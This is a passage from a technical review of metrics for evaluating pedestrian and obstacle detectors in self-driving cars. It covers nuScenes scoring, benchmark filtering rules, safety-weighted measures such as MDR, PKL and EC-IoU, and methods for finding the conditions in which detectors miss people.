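mAP = (1 / (10 × 4)) × Σ AP(class, distance), summed over 10 classes and 4 distances

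The main score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), combines mAP with five kinds of error in the boxes that match within 2 m:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The errors are in position (metres), size (1 minus the IoU once the boxes are aligned), heading (radians), velocity (m/s) and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing (the share that is wrong). Each is an average over classes. For PointPillars, the lidar detector from the last section, mAP was 0.305 and the errors were 0.52, 0.29, 0.50, 0.32 and 0.37:

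NDS = (1.525 + 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63) / 10 ≈ 0.45

Pedestrians are only one of ten classes, so a detector that missed every pedestrian could still get about the same NDS as one that often detects them. If PointPillars had reported no pedestrians, its pedestrian AP would have dropped from 0.597 to zero, and the rules would have set all its pedestrian errors to 1. Recalculating from the published results for each class gives an mAP of 0.245 and an NDS of 0.383. MonoDIS, the best camera-only entry in the 2019 contest, had an NDS of 0.384 and a pedestrian AP of 0.370.

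A single score does, however, make it harder to pick the most flattering result. Fong, Liong and colleagues (2025) note in *nuScenes Revisited* that KITTI ranks each class and difficulty level separately, and that most papers then compare only cars at medium difficulty. They also cite evidence that NDS predicts planner performance better than mAP does. NDS is therefore a reasonable choice for comparing research models, but anyone judging safety needs separate results for pedestrians.

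### People who don't count

A scoring program can only record a miss if the person is on its list, and the rules take many people off it.

Waymo leaves out every labelled box that contains no lidar points. The nuScenes team discarded boxes with neither lidar nor radar points, because these objects were probably hidden or far away. MMDetection3D, a widely used software toolkit, counts a nuScenes box as valid only if it contains at least one point from either sensor. Annotators can hardly place a box accurately without a measurement, but these rules also exclude pedestrians whom the sensors failed to pick up. If the lidar hits 90 of 100 pedestrians and the detector finds 81 of those 90, its recall is 90% under Waymo's rule but 81% when all 100 are counted.

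Waymo divides the remaining objects into two difficulty levels. Level 1 covers objects with more than five lidar points, unless annotators marked them as hard. Level 2 adds the hard ones and those with one to five points. A Level 1 score therefore doesn't measure how often a detector misses people with five or fewer lidar points.

Distance limits exclude more people from the score. According to the settings in d3d, another toolkit, nuScenes scores pedestrians only up to 40 m away, cars up to 50 m, and traffic cones and barriers up to 30 m. By the stopping formula from the first section, a car with a half-second delay can stop within 40 m from about 69 km/h on a dry road and about 50 km/h on a slippery one. At higher speeds, it would have to start braking for pedestrians who are too far away to count in the nuScenes score. Argoverse 2 scores objects up to 150 m away.

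The nuScenes benchmark drops classes with fewer than 10,000 labels, including wheelchairs, pushchairs, animals and debris, all of which its annotators labelled. A detector that missed every wheelchair user would lose no points. If a detector found a wheelchair user and labelled the box "pedestrian", the box would count as a false alarm.

Leaving objects out can also make a score more relevant. PointPillars had an AP of 1% for bicycles on nuScenes. When Caesar and colleagues counted only boxes on roads and pavements, the AP rose to 30%, probably because many of the other bicycles were parked and partly hidden. A bicycle in a courtyard matters little for driving, so the higher figure may be more useful.

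### The "reasonable" subset

Camera-based pedestrian benchmarks often use a filter called the "reasonable" subset. On CityPersons, a dataset of people in city street images, it includes pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), first presented at a workshop in 2022, shows that this filter can exclude a pedestrian standing directly in front of the car. But it includes someone 50 pixels tall, who is roughly 80 m away.

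They replaced the filter with one based on pixel-level labels, which show who is hidden and by what. Then they split the clearly visible pedestrians into those nearer and farther than 22 m, the distance within which a car travelling at 30 km/h could stop on a slippery road, with a margin. Only 348 of the 1,617 clearly visible pedestrians were nearer than that, so the usual score depends mostly on the distant ones.

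Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and scored them by log-average miss rate, where lower is better. This is the geometric mean of the miss rates at nine settings that allow between 0.01 and 1 false alarms per image.

| Network design | "Reasonable" subset | Nearby pedestrians | Nearby pedestrians, random false alarms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGC-HRNet-w32 | 9.1% | 3.8% | 1.6% |
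| MDLA-UP-34 | 10.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% |
| CSP-ResNet-50 | 11.0% | 5.2% | 2.2% |
| FPN-ResNet-50 | 11.6% | 4.5% | 1.9% |

The last column ignores false alarms close to a real pedestrian, such as a second box on the same person, because these disturb a car less than a false alarm on an empty road. The design that ranked last on the usual score ranked second on nearby pedestrians, while the design that ranked second on the usual score fell to last when those false alarms were ignored. The differences are small and the confidence intervals for nearby pedestrians overlap, so the new order is uncertain. But a developer who chose a detector by the usual score would have little assurance that it was the best at finding people close to the car.

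The 22 m boundary is too short for most city driving. At 50 km/h, the same formula gives 45 m, and many of the people the study calls "background" would be within that distance.

### One threshold on the road

AP and the log-average miss rate combine results from many confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one, or one per class. In the toy example, a threshold that keeps all five boxes gives each detector a miss rate of 20%, and one that keeps only the first three gives 40%. The AP is 0.76 either way, so subtracting it from 1 does not give a miss rate.

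AP also depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving all of detector B's scores would not change its AP, but a car with a confidence threshold of 0.5 might then discard every box.

Kaul and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared three combinations of detector and tracker at a threshold of 0.1. On nuScenes, BEVFusion, which uses lidar and cameras, found 60% of cars. The lidar detector Megvii, paired with the tracker AB3DMOT, found 70% but also produced 36,239 false car tracks, compared with 3,440 for BEVFusion. The same threshold was stricter for BEVFusion than for Megvii, so the recall figures do not show which is better at finding cars. Kaul and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing detectors at equal recall instead.

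For a safety assessment, it matters how many false alarms a car must tolerate to miss nobody nearby. Feifel and colleagues looked for the threshold at which each of their 44 detectors missed the fewest nearby pedestrians. Seven still missed someone at a threshold of 0.01, although never more than one person in 348. The best result was 0.48 phantom pedestrians per image, not counting boxes close to real pedestrians. At ten frames a second, the car's tracker would have to filter out about five phantoms a second. The usual averages give little weight to such low thresholds, and they didn't predict which detectors would produce the fewest phantoms there.

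The nuScenes tracking benchmark comes closer to measuring what a car needs, because it records how long a system takes to first detect each object and the longest gap in detection after that. In 2019, MonoDIS had the shortest gaps of the three systems tested, even though the best lidar system scored much higher overall. This result appears only in a secondary column, but it deserves more attention because the length of a gap matters so much for braking. Fong and colleagues add that no tracking metric explicitly covers the highest recall a system can reach, which is important to know where misses must be very rare.

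### Current scores

The highest nuScenes scores have risen considerably since 2019, when the best contest entry had an NDS of 0.63 and an mAP of 0.53. In November 2025, EA-LSS led HyperAI's ranking of published models, *3D Object Detection On Nuscenes*, with an NDS of 0.78 and an mAP of 0.77. Fong and colleagues find that progress has slowed recently. HyperAI's ranking has columns for mAP and the five errors but none for pedestrians, and the default view of the official nuScenes leaderboard doesn't show classes separately either.

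Results for pedestrians alone are easier to find for camera images. The lowest log-average miss rate that Feifel and colleagues list for the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons is 8.7%, from the 2022 model F2DNet. For pedestrians who are less than 65% visible, F2DNet's rate is 32.6%, and some other models exceed 50%. People step out from behind parked cars, so the rate for these partly hidden pedestrians is at least as relevant to a car driving in a city as the rate for the "reasonable" subset.

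These figures don't measure how often a car on the road misses objects. Some research models are too slow to run in a moving car. Others use data that a car could not have. The NDS of BEVFormer v2, a camera detector, rose from 0.498 to 0.529 when it also used images recorded after the moment it was analysing. Companies that run driverless cars also use their own detectors, sensors and trackers, which public leaderboards don't test.

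The recordings differ from ordinary driving too. From about 15 hours of driving, Caesar and colleagues chose interesting scenes, such as those with heavy traffic, rare objects or people crossing illegally. This probably makes nuScenes harder than an average journey through the same streets. But the training and test scenes come from the same districts, and Fong and colleagues cite a finding that over 80% of validation and test samples lie within 5 m of a training sample. They defend this for robotaxis, which stay within a mapped area, but it makes a good score weak evidence of how a detector would perform in another city.

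## Deciding which detection errors are dangerous

Average precision gave detectors A and B in the toy example the same score, although B missed the person crossing in front of the car and A missed only someone far away on the pavement. A score that ranks A above B must weight the two misses differently, which requires judging which errors lead to crashes. Researchers have based that judgement on where an object is heading, how hard the car would have to brake for it, how the planner would react, or whether the predicted box covers the side that the car could hit. They have checked very few of these scores against real or simulated collisions.

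### Distance, path and time

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give every object a weight between 0 and 1. They assume that the car and the object both keep their present speed and direction. From this they work out how far away the object is now (d), how close it will come to the car (r), and how long it will take to get there (t). Each quantity becomes a score that falls from 1 to 0 as it approaches a limit chosen by the user. For distance, the score is

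κd = max(0, 1 − d²/Dmax²)

and the scores for r and t have the same form. The object's weight is then

κ = 1 − (1 − κd)(1 − κr)(1 − κt)

so one high score is enough for a high weight. Safety-weighted recall is the weight of the objects found divided by the weight of all objects. Ceccarelli and Montecchi weight precision in a similar way, so that a phantom just in front of the car costs more than a distant one.

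Suppose the car in the toy example is driving at 10 m/s. The person crossing is 1.5 m to one side of the car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. The other four people are standing still 5 m to the side of the path. The table uses two sets of limits from the paper.

| | Limits of 25 m, 5 m and 2 s | Limits of 30 m, 20 m and 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| Weight: crossing, 15 m | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weight: pavement, 10 m | 0.95 | 1.00 |
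| Weight: pavement, 18 m | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Weight: pavement, 25 m | 0 | 1.00 |
| Weight: pavement, 38 m | 0 | 0.99 |
| Safety-weighted recall of detector A | 100% | 80% |
| Safety-weighted recall of detector B | 60% | 80% |

The detectors' scores differ clearly under the tighter limits. Under the wider ones, everyone ahead of the car gets almost full weight, so the score is nearly the same as ordinary recall.

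The same thing happened with real detectors when Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine of them on the cars in nuScenes, using 1,500 combinations of limits. The ranking differed from the usual one in 567 combinations when a match had to lie within 0.5 m, and in 1,425 when it could be up to 4 m away. This shows that the weights matter, but not which ranking is right, because the experiment involved no driving. Ceccarelli and Montecchi advise setting the limits from the intended use before picking a detector. Someone who picks the detector first can look for limits that favour it.

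Tight limits can also exclude people who are at risk. The left-hand column gives no weight to a person waiting at the kerb 38 m away, yet a car at 50 km/h on a slippery road needs 39 m to stop if that person steps out. Assuming constant speed and direction is reasonable for most cars over a second or two, but poor for a child standing next to the road.

The recall formula has a smaller flaw. For each object the detector finds, the numerator uses the weight calculated from the detector's own estimates of position and speed. A detector that overestimates the danger from the people it finds can therefore offset some of the recall it loses by missing someone else.

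### How badly someone would be hurt

Weights based only on movement treat a cyclist and a lorry alike. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) also considers the likely injury. Its metric starts with standard measures of how many objects the software finds and how well its boxes fit. It then checks for missed objects that are, or soon will be, closer than the minimum safe gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of safe driving. The worst of these misses determines the factor by which the score is multiplied: 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it could cause minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. A second factor penalises detection delays longer than 0.1 s and reaches zero once the delay is as long as the car's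 braking time.

One example of the safety score uses a KITTI scene with the speeds raised so that a collision would follow. The detector found five of the nine objects with no false alarms, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 56%. It missed a cyclist in the danger zone, so its safety score was zero. On a larger set of KITTI recordings, the camera detector Faster R-CNN had a higher mAP than YOLOv3 (0.64 against 0.51) but a slightly lower safety score (0.46 against 0.48).

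The same research group at the University of Tübingen revised the method in Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, which also scores lane detection. For each object, they multiply a criticality C by a severity I. For vehicles, one part of the criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC), in seconds:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This gives 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four. Other terms cover near misses and vehicles approaching from behind. The final score counts the most dangerous error 16 times and the next one four times, so that many easy detections cannot hide it. (The paper describes sorting the errors in increasing order, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous one, but its stated aim requires the reverse.)

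Severity comes from statistical models of real crashes, which is an improvement on the four fixed steps. For a pedestrian of age A whom a car hits at V km/h, the probability of death or serious injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(2.9893 − 0.0013V² − 0.0286A))

For a 40-year-old pedestrian, the probability of serious injury is 80% at 50 km/h and 34% at 30 km/h. EPSM then treats any probability below 50% as harmless to the pedestrian, so the 34% chance of serious injury at 30 km/h falls in the same band as damage to bodywork.

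The fixed time limits are a bigger problem. At 100 km/h on a dry road, the car from the first section needs 78 m to stop, so it must react when a stationary vehicle is still 2.8 seconds away, where C is only 0.29. On a slippery road it must react 5.1 seconds away, where C is almost zero. The score therefore gives little weight to misses when a detection would still prevent the crash. The safe gaps that Volk and colleagues use avoid this because they are longer at higher speeds and on slippery roads.

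For pedestrians, EPSM sets C to 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they would walk in four seconds, or about 5 to 6 m. For someone standing still, the radius is zero. A car at 50 km/h covers 6 m in less than half a second, so the circle contains only people the car can hardly avoid. The paper does not specify what applies to pedestrians outside the circle.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 scenarios from DeepAccident, a dataset of simulated crashes, using a statistical model in place of a real detector. In one scenario, the software misses a car approaching from the left. As the car comes closer over 28 frames, the object score drops from 0.74 to 0.04, as its designers intended, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. But every scenario ends in a crash, so the test cannot measure how often EPSM would flag harmless misses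 as dangerous.

The verbal grades don't mean much either. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good, low probability of minor injuries", while Gamerdinger and colleagues give the same range the same injury description but call it "bad". Neither paper fitted the grades to injuries in real traffic, so the scores are suitable for comparing systems but not for deciding whether one is safe enough.

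### The braking that a miss would demand

Kaul and colleagues express the danger of a miss in a physical unit. Their Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the hardest braking that the car would have needed at any moment while the detector was missing the object. If the object is standing still or moving at constant speed, the braking needed in one frame is

a = Δv² / (2(R − Δv × t))

where Δv is the speed at which the car is closing in, R the distance to the object and t a reaction time of 0.3 s.

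Suppose the car drives at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) towards a stopped car, and the detector misses it until it is 20 m away. The last missed frame is the most demanding:

a = 13.9² / (2(20 − 13.9 × 0.3)) ≈ 6.1 m/s²

If the detector had found the car at 30 m, the MDR would have been 3.7 m/s², and at 40 m it would have been 2.7 m/s². Kaul and colleagues classify an MDR of up to 2 m/s² as safe, 2 to 4 as moderate, 4 to 6 as critical and more than 6 as imminent. They cap the MDR at 10 m/s², roughly the limit for emergency braking.

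These grades assume a dry road. On the slippery road from the first section, which allows braking at only 3 m/s², the "moderate" miss at 30 m would end in a collision. The formula also slightly underestimates the braking needed, because it measures R to the centre of the object. The rear bumper of a 4.5 m car is 2.25 m nearer than its centre, so stopping short of it in the 20 m case requires 7.1 m/s².

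The full version of MDR also accounts for the object's own acceleration. This matters because a car ahead travelling at the same speed has an infinite time to collision at the instant it starts to brake. Of 3,237 missed objects that required braking at more than 3 m/s², 32% had a time to collision above four seconds, so a filter with a four-second cutoff would have excluded them.

False alarms are measured separately by False Speed Reduction (FSR), which is the average braking a false alarm would require multiplied by how long it lasts. One that required 1.46 m/s² for 12 seconds scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 seconds scored about 9.5 m/s. FSR is useful for ranking false alarms, but its values are not literal losses of speed. The highest in the study is 200 m/s (720 km/h), which is faster than any road car can travel.

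Kaul and colleagues applied both measures to their three combinations of detector and tracker on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, counting cars and trucks but not pedestrians. Between 65% and 93% of errors fell below the danger thresholds, depending on the system and the type of error, so a plain count of errors greatly overstates how many are dangerous by these measures.

The count of "critical" misses also overstates the danger. On nuScenes, about 90% of the missed cars with a critical MDR were outside the vehicle's path (more than 1.75 m to the side), and they were typically over 20 m to the side. This happens because of the filter that decides which objects to score. The filter draws the region each vehicle could reach under typical acceleration and keeps any pair whose regions overlap within five seconds. With a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², each region spreads by ½ × 2 × 5² = 25 m to either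 side, so two cars 50 m apart on separate roads can count as a possible collision.

This filter kept 98% of missed objects. A stricter filter, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, kept 2%. The right figure must lie between the two, because the first filter keeps traffic on the far side of the road and the stricter one drops any car that might turn. Neither filter uses a map, and adding one would probably be the most useful improvement.

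The wide filter is easier to justify for pedestrians, because they can change direction at any moment. Lyssenko and colleagues, as summarised by Kaul and colleagues, calculated a pedestrian's time to collision from the region the person could reach. They also adapted the training of pedestrian detectors to take safety into account.

A third measure, Lateral Evasion Acceleration, is the sideways acceleration needed to steer around an object. In one nuScenes scene, the detector missed a car in the same lane for 38 frames. The MDR reached its cap of 10 m/s², but a gentle lane change at about 0.5 m/s² would have avoided the car. Changing lanes helps only if the next lane is free and something other than the detector has alerted the planner to the car.

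If the 90% applies equally to all three systems, each still missed about 80 cars in roughly 50 minutes of recordings that were in its path and required hard braking. Kaul and colleagues suggest inspecting such cases more closely, but explicitly do not offer them as evidence for certification.

### What the planner would have done

All the scores so far use simple physics in place of the software that drives the car. Philion and colleagues proposed to ask a planner instead. Their metric, planning KL-divergence (PKL), runs the planner twice, once on the true objects and once on the detected ones, and measures how far the two plans differ. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

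KL = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x)), summed over the possible paths x

Here p(x) is the probability that the planner assigns to path x when given the true objects, and q(x) is the probability it assigns when given the detected objects.

In the toy example, a planner that receives all five pedestrians might give 80% to stopping, 15% to slowing down and 5% to driving on. When detector B misses the person crossing, the planner might give 5% to stopping, 15% to slowing down and 80% to driving on. The divergence is

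0.80 × ln(0.80/0.05) + 0.15 × ln(0.15/0.15) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.80) ≈ 2.1

When detector A misses the person 38 m away on the pavement, the probabilities might shift by one percentage point, to 79%, 16% and 5%, giving a divergence of 0.0004. The two detectors' PKL scores then differ by a factor of about 5,000, without anyone having to choose a distance limit.

But PKL is only as reliable as the planner used to compute it. A planner that ignores pedestrians will produce the same plan whether or not the detector finds them, so PKL will be zero. In Tempe, the prediction software did not predict that the woman would cross. With that software, PKL might hardly have changed if the detector had missed her.

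PKL also doesn't show which way the plan changed. If the detector reports a phantom pedestrian on an empty road, the planner may switch from an 80% probability of driving on to an 80% probability of stopping. The divergence is again 2.1, the same as for failing to stop for a real person. Kaul and colleagues add that, unlike a braking rate, a PKL value has no physical meaning for a single error.

The little evidence available does not favour PKL. In *USC*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) cite a validation study by Schreier in which NDS, the ordinary nuScenes score, correlated better with collision rates than the planner-based PKL did. They take this as a sign that errors in the position and size of boxes deserve attention in their own right.

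### Covering the side that faces the car

A detector can find an object but draw its box in a dangerously wrong place. Deng and colleagues addressed this with Support Distance Error, which measures the error in the lengthwise and sideways distances from the car to the object's edges. They designed it for outlines drawn from lidar points, so it cannot be applied directly to detectors that report boxes.

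Liao and colleagues wrote a similar requirement for boxes and called it Uncompromising Spatial Constraints (USC). Seen from the car, the predicted box must hide the whole object. Seen from above, the side of the box that faces the car must be no farther away than the real one. The score for a matched box is the product of two terms:

USC = IoGT × ADR

IoGT is the share of the true box that the predicted box covers in the view from the car. ADR, the average distance ratio, compares the nearest point and the outermost visible corners on the left and right:

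ADR = ∛(product over the three points of: true distance / larger of true and predicted distance)

Each ratio is 1 if the predicted point is at the right distance or too near, and less than 1 if it is too far. (The group's 2026 paper prints a different formula, with "max" where the text implies "min". Taken literally, it would not penalise a box that is too far away, and a box that is too near would get more than full marks.)

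Take a car 4 m long whose rear is 20 m ahead, and two predicted boxes of the right size, one placed 1 m too near and the other 1 m too far:

| Predicted box | IoU | Error of the centre | USC | EC-IoU (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m too near | 0.60 | 1 m | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| 1 m too far | 0.60 | 1 m | 0.86 | 0.54 |

The usual measures score the boxes equally, but USC scores the nearer one higher because a planner using that box would stop short of the real car.

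However, USC cannot exceed 1, so it does not distinguish a perfect box from one that is much too large or too near. A planner that received such boxes would brake for empty road. For this reason the group added ego-centric IoU (EC-IoU), which works like ordinary IoU but gives more weight to the parts of the object near the car. In Liao and colleagues' 2026 paper, the weight of a point is

w = (distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

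and, with P for the predicted box and G for the true one,

EC-IoU = weighted area of overlap / (weighted area of G + area of P − area of overlap)

With α = 0 this is ordinary IoU, and a larger α makes the near side count for more.

EC-IoU can substantially change the result of a comparison. Liao and colleagues used it to study an intersection in Garching, near Munich, where a car received extra data from roadside sensors. With ordinary IoU as the matching rule, the roadside data raised the lidar system's mAP from 57.0% to 67.5%. With EC-IoU, mAP rose only from 55.1% to 55.8%. The system with roadside data tended to place boxes slightly too far from the car, which ordinary IoU penalises no more than placing them too close. A version with both cameras and lidar kept most of its advantage under EC-IoU.

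Both scores apply only to objects that the detector has found, so they are no help in counting missed pedestrians. To cover misses and false alarms too, Liao and colleagues average USC over all matched boxes and all classes, which gives mAUSC, and combine it with the nuScenes score:

NDS-USC = ½ × (NDS + mAUSC)

A few more missed pedestrians lower this only through NDS, where they already have little influence.

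### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

NDS-USC is one of the few scores that its designers have compared with collisions. They connected detectors to an automatic emergency braking function and ran them in a closed-loop simulation, where the braking affects what happens next. Then they calculated how closely each score followed the collision rate:

| Score | Correlation with the collision rate (absolute value) |
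|---|---|
| mAP | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| mAUSC | 0.814 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

The order is plausible, but the numbers come from twelve camera detectors, ten of which were fine-tuned versions of a single model. Even if all twelve had been independent, the 95% confidence intervals would overlap, running from 0.21 to 0.91 for mAP and from 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC. The true uncertainty is larger because ten related detectors provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Each detector also completed only 100 simulated runs, so if one had a true collision rate of 20%, chance alone could easily move the measured rate by eight percentage points.

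The simulated task was valet parking, in which a car moves slowly and passes close to other objects, so a half-metre error in a box's position can cause a collision. On a fast road, detecting the object early enough matters more. The experiment is decent evidence that box placement affects collisions at close range, but it gives little reason to expect a correlation of 0.925 for lidar detectors or for pedestrians at 50 km/h.

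Liao and colleagues later went a step further and converted a detection score into crashes per year. They assumed that an intersection has 10.95 collisions a year with human drivers and 5.48 once automated cars join the traffic. Roadside sensors raised the EC-mAP, which is mAP with EC-IoU as the matching rule, by 7.5 points. To turn the points into collisions, they used the slope of a linear regression:

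reduction = correlation × (spread of collisions / spread of EC-mAP) × gain = 0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 ≈ 2.8

This leaves 2.67 collisions a year, about half as many as without the sensors. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions are strong, but the method has a more basic fault. The slope should be calculated from how much collision rates vary among detectors of different quality, but the method uses the square root of 5.48, which is the random variation from year to year at one intersection and is unrelated to detector quality. With four times as many collisions to begin with, the same formula would predict a reduction of 26% instead of 51%, even with identical sensors and software. With 1.44 collisions a year, it predicts that the sensors would prevent every one.

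### Training detectors to avoid dangerous errors

A measure such as EC-IoU can also guide training. A neural network learns by reducing a loss, a number that grows with its errors, and most detectors use a loss that treats errors in all directions alike. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned two camera detectors, PGD and PETR, with a loss based on EC-IoU. Both improved slightly on the safety-oriented score and on the ordinary ones. PETR's NDS-USC rose from 64.1% to 64.8% and its NDS from 52.1% to 52.5%, each averaged over three runs.

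Liao and colleagues also tested the EC-IoU loss in SparseDrive, a model that detects objects, predicts their movements and plans a path, with all parts trained together. They added the loss to the detection part, changed nothing else, and averaged the results of ten training runs for each version.

| | Original loss | With EC-IoU (α = 2) | With EC-IoU (α = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDS | 52.43% | 51.68% | 51.46% |
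| EC-IoU of matched boxes | 42.46% | 43.15% | 43.25% |
| Collision rate | 0.111% | 0.086% | 0.078% |
| Deviation from the human driver's path | 0.59 m | 0.60 m | 0.60 m |

With the stronger weighting, the collision rate fell by 30% while the nuScenes detection score (NDS) dropped by about one point. A developer who selected models by NDS would have rejected the version with the fewest collisions. In a scene where another car cuts in, the retrained model slowed down earlier than the original.

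Part of the gain may come from simply adding a second loss. The comparison lacks a version with an ordinary IoU loss, which would have isolated the effect of weighting the near side. But α = 4 did better than α = 2, which suggests that the weighting contributed.

The collision rate needs careful interpretation because it comes from an open-loop test on nuScenes recordings. The model plans a path from a recorded scene, and a program checks whether this path would hit any road user at their recorded positions. The car never drives the path, so the next scene starts where the human driver took the car. Other road users do not brake or step aside in response to the plan. Such a test can make a model look safer than it is, because small errors do not add up, but also more dangerous, because a real car would often correct a bad plan a moment later. The test also includes few emergencies, because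 nuScenes contains ordinary driving without crashes.

The 0.111% rate is the share of planned paths that collide, not a number of crashes per hour or per kilometre. The validation set has about 6,000 labelled frames. If each yields one planned path, the fall from 0.111% to 0.078% means about five colliding paths per training run instead of seven. Averaging ten runs reduces the randomness of training, but all ten are tested on the same few difficult scenes. The result is a good reason to repeat the experiment in closed-loop simulation.

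### Choosing a metric

MDR is well suited to ranking failures for an engineer to fix, because it gives each missed object a value in m/s² that can be compared with the deceleration the road's grip allows. The engineer should first use a map to remove vehicles on other carriageways, but should keep pedestrians near the kerb.

A miss that one planner tolerates can be fatal with another, so the best way to compare detectors for a particular car is to run each one with the car's own tracker and planner in closed-loop simulation. Planning KL-divergence (PKL) takes less computation and can serve as a first test if the planner reacts sensibly to pedestrians. Without a planner, weighted recall is a reasonable substitute, provided that before seeing any results the engineers set the distance and time limits at which an object's weight falls to zero. They can derive these limits from the stopping distance.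 At 50 km/h on a slippery road, the car needs 39 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.8 seconds without braking, so the limits must be well beyond both figures.

USC and EC-IoU are the right tools for finding and correcting boxes that leave part of an object exposed, but they should always be used alongside a measure of recall.

None of these scores can serve as the allowed miss rate in a safety requirement. A weighted recall of 95% could come from many harmless misses or from a single fatal one, and no formula converts it into crashes per hour. To set an allowed miss rate, engineers need to count dangerous runs of misses in a defined situation, such as the 14 missed frames out of 55 in the stopped-car example. Publishing the unweighted number of pedestrians missed within the stopping distance is also useful, because readers can interpret it without accepting anyone's weights.

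## Finding the conditions in which people and obstacles are missed

Suppose a detector misses 80% of pedestrians on wet, unlit roads and 3% of those on all other roads. If only 2% of the pedestrians in the test data are on wet, unlit roads, the average miss rate is 4.5%, and a tester can't infer the 80% rate from that average. To find it, the tester must first suspect that pedestrians on wet, unlit roads should be counted separately.

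Engineers use the term "triggering condition" for a circumstance that makes a car respond hazardously even though nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 requires developers to look for these conditions, and some are hard to guess. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the standard in which the software ignores a person on a skateboard because the person moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

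### Starting with a checklist

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, experts take each part of a plant and ask what would happen if some quantity were too high, too low, absent or reversed. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They followed the light from its source through the air to the objects, and from there through the lens and electronics into the algorithm. They described these stages with 52 parameters, such as the transparency of the air, and combined each with 17 guide words, such as "no", "more", "part of" and "faster". In a year, they identified 947 distinct hazards from the 884 combinations.

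One combination can produce several hazards. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" light sources can overexpose the image, but they can also leave too few shadows for software that relies on them. "Part of" suggests a partly hidden object, and "faster" suggests an object that moves faster than expected, which would have covered the skateboarder case.

The tester then removes the hazards that cannot occur in the car's operational design domain and looks for a recording of each remaining hazard. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* found that public datasets concentrate on standard situations and contain few of the listed hazards. It also describes WildDash, a new dataset that fills some of the gaps.

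The original checklist covers only cameras. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters, 2024) reports that Zendel's group later extended the analysis to lidar and found hazards that affect both sensors, such as transparent and reflective objects. These hazards deserve priority because combining cameras with lidar gives little protection against them.

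Hazards can also occur together. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) proposes separate error targets for each condition but warns that the number of combinations grows very quickly. Ten conditions with three levels each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Covering every pair of levels from different conditions is far easier, since there are only 405 pairs and each recording covers 45 of them. But this may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

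### Searching recordings and simulations

A checklist contains only the conditions experts thought of, so testers also search recordings for misses. Most recordings are unlabeled, but a miss often leaves signs in the data. If a pedestrian's track begins 12 m away on an open street, she was probably also there, undetected, at 30 m. An object detected by the lidar but not the camera can also indicate a miss. Annotators can check these cases and look for what they have in common. If no sensor ever detected a person, the recording shows no sign of the miss unless the car hit them.

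Gu and colleagues search for types of crossing instead. They simulated 104 patterns. Eight have one of four groupings of up to three people walking from either side, and the other 96 pair groupings from both sides with six different delays (4 × 4 × 6). Their software turns the movement in each pattern into something like a barcode and looks for similar barcodes in real videos. A tester could use this to see which kinds of crossing are rare in a dataset. But the software makes the barcodes of real crossings from the boxes of YOLO, a camera detector, so it will miss anyone YOLO misses. Gu and colleagues describe YOLO as weak at separating people in groups.

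Simulation can create situations that no one has recorded. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) runs generated scenarios in Unity, a 3D game engine. It counts a scenario as a triggering condition if a safety measure g falls below zero at any moment of the run. For example, g could be the distance to the nearest pedestrian minus one metre.

This rule is easy to automate, but it doesn't identify the cause. If the car fails in a scenario with rain, low sun and a parked van, the tester must rerun it, removing one of them at a time, to find the cause. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) uses a more helpful definition, in which a test scenario consists of a triggering condition and an operational situation.

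Simulated images also need checking against real ones. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that they can look realistic to a person but still differ from real data in ways that make the test results meaningless.

### Distance, occlusion and posture

Once testers have a list of conditions, they can split the test data by condition and compare miss rates. Kuznietsov and colleagues did this for 3D pedestrian detection, testing six detectors on the nuScenes validation data. With thresholds that balanced precision and recall, the three camera detectors missed 43% to 48% of pedestrians and the three lidar detectors missed 15% to 37%.

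The camera detectors' performance depended most on distance and on how much of the person was visible. Occlusion affected the lidar detectors too, but they were more sensitive than the camera detectors to posture and movement. The lidar detectors missed people who were standing, sitting or lying down more often than people who were walking. Kuznietsov and colleagues suggest that this is because the number and strength of laser reflections vary with posture. It may also be because lidar detectors on nuScenes usually merge several successive scans, in which a walking person leaves a trail of points. The results are a reason to test detectors separately on people waiting at the kerb and people who have fallen in the road.

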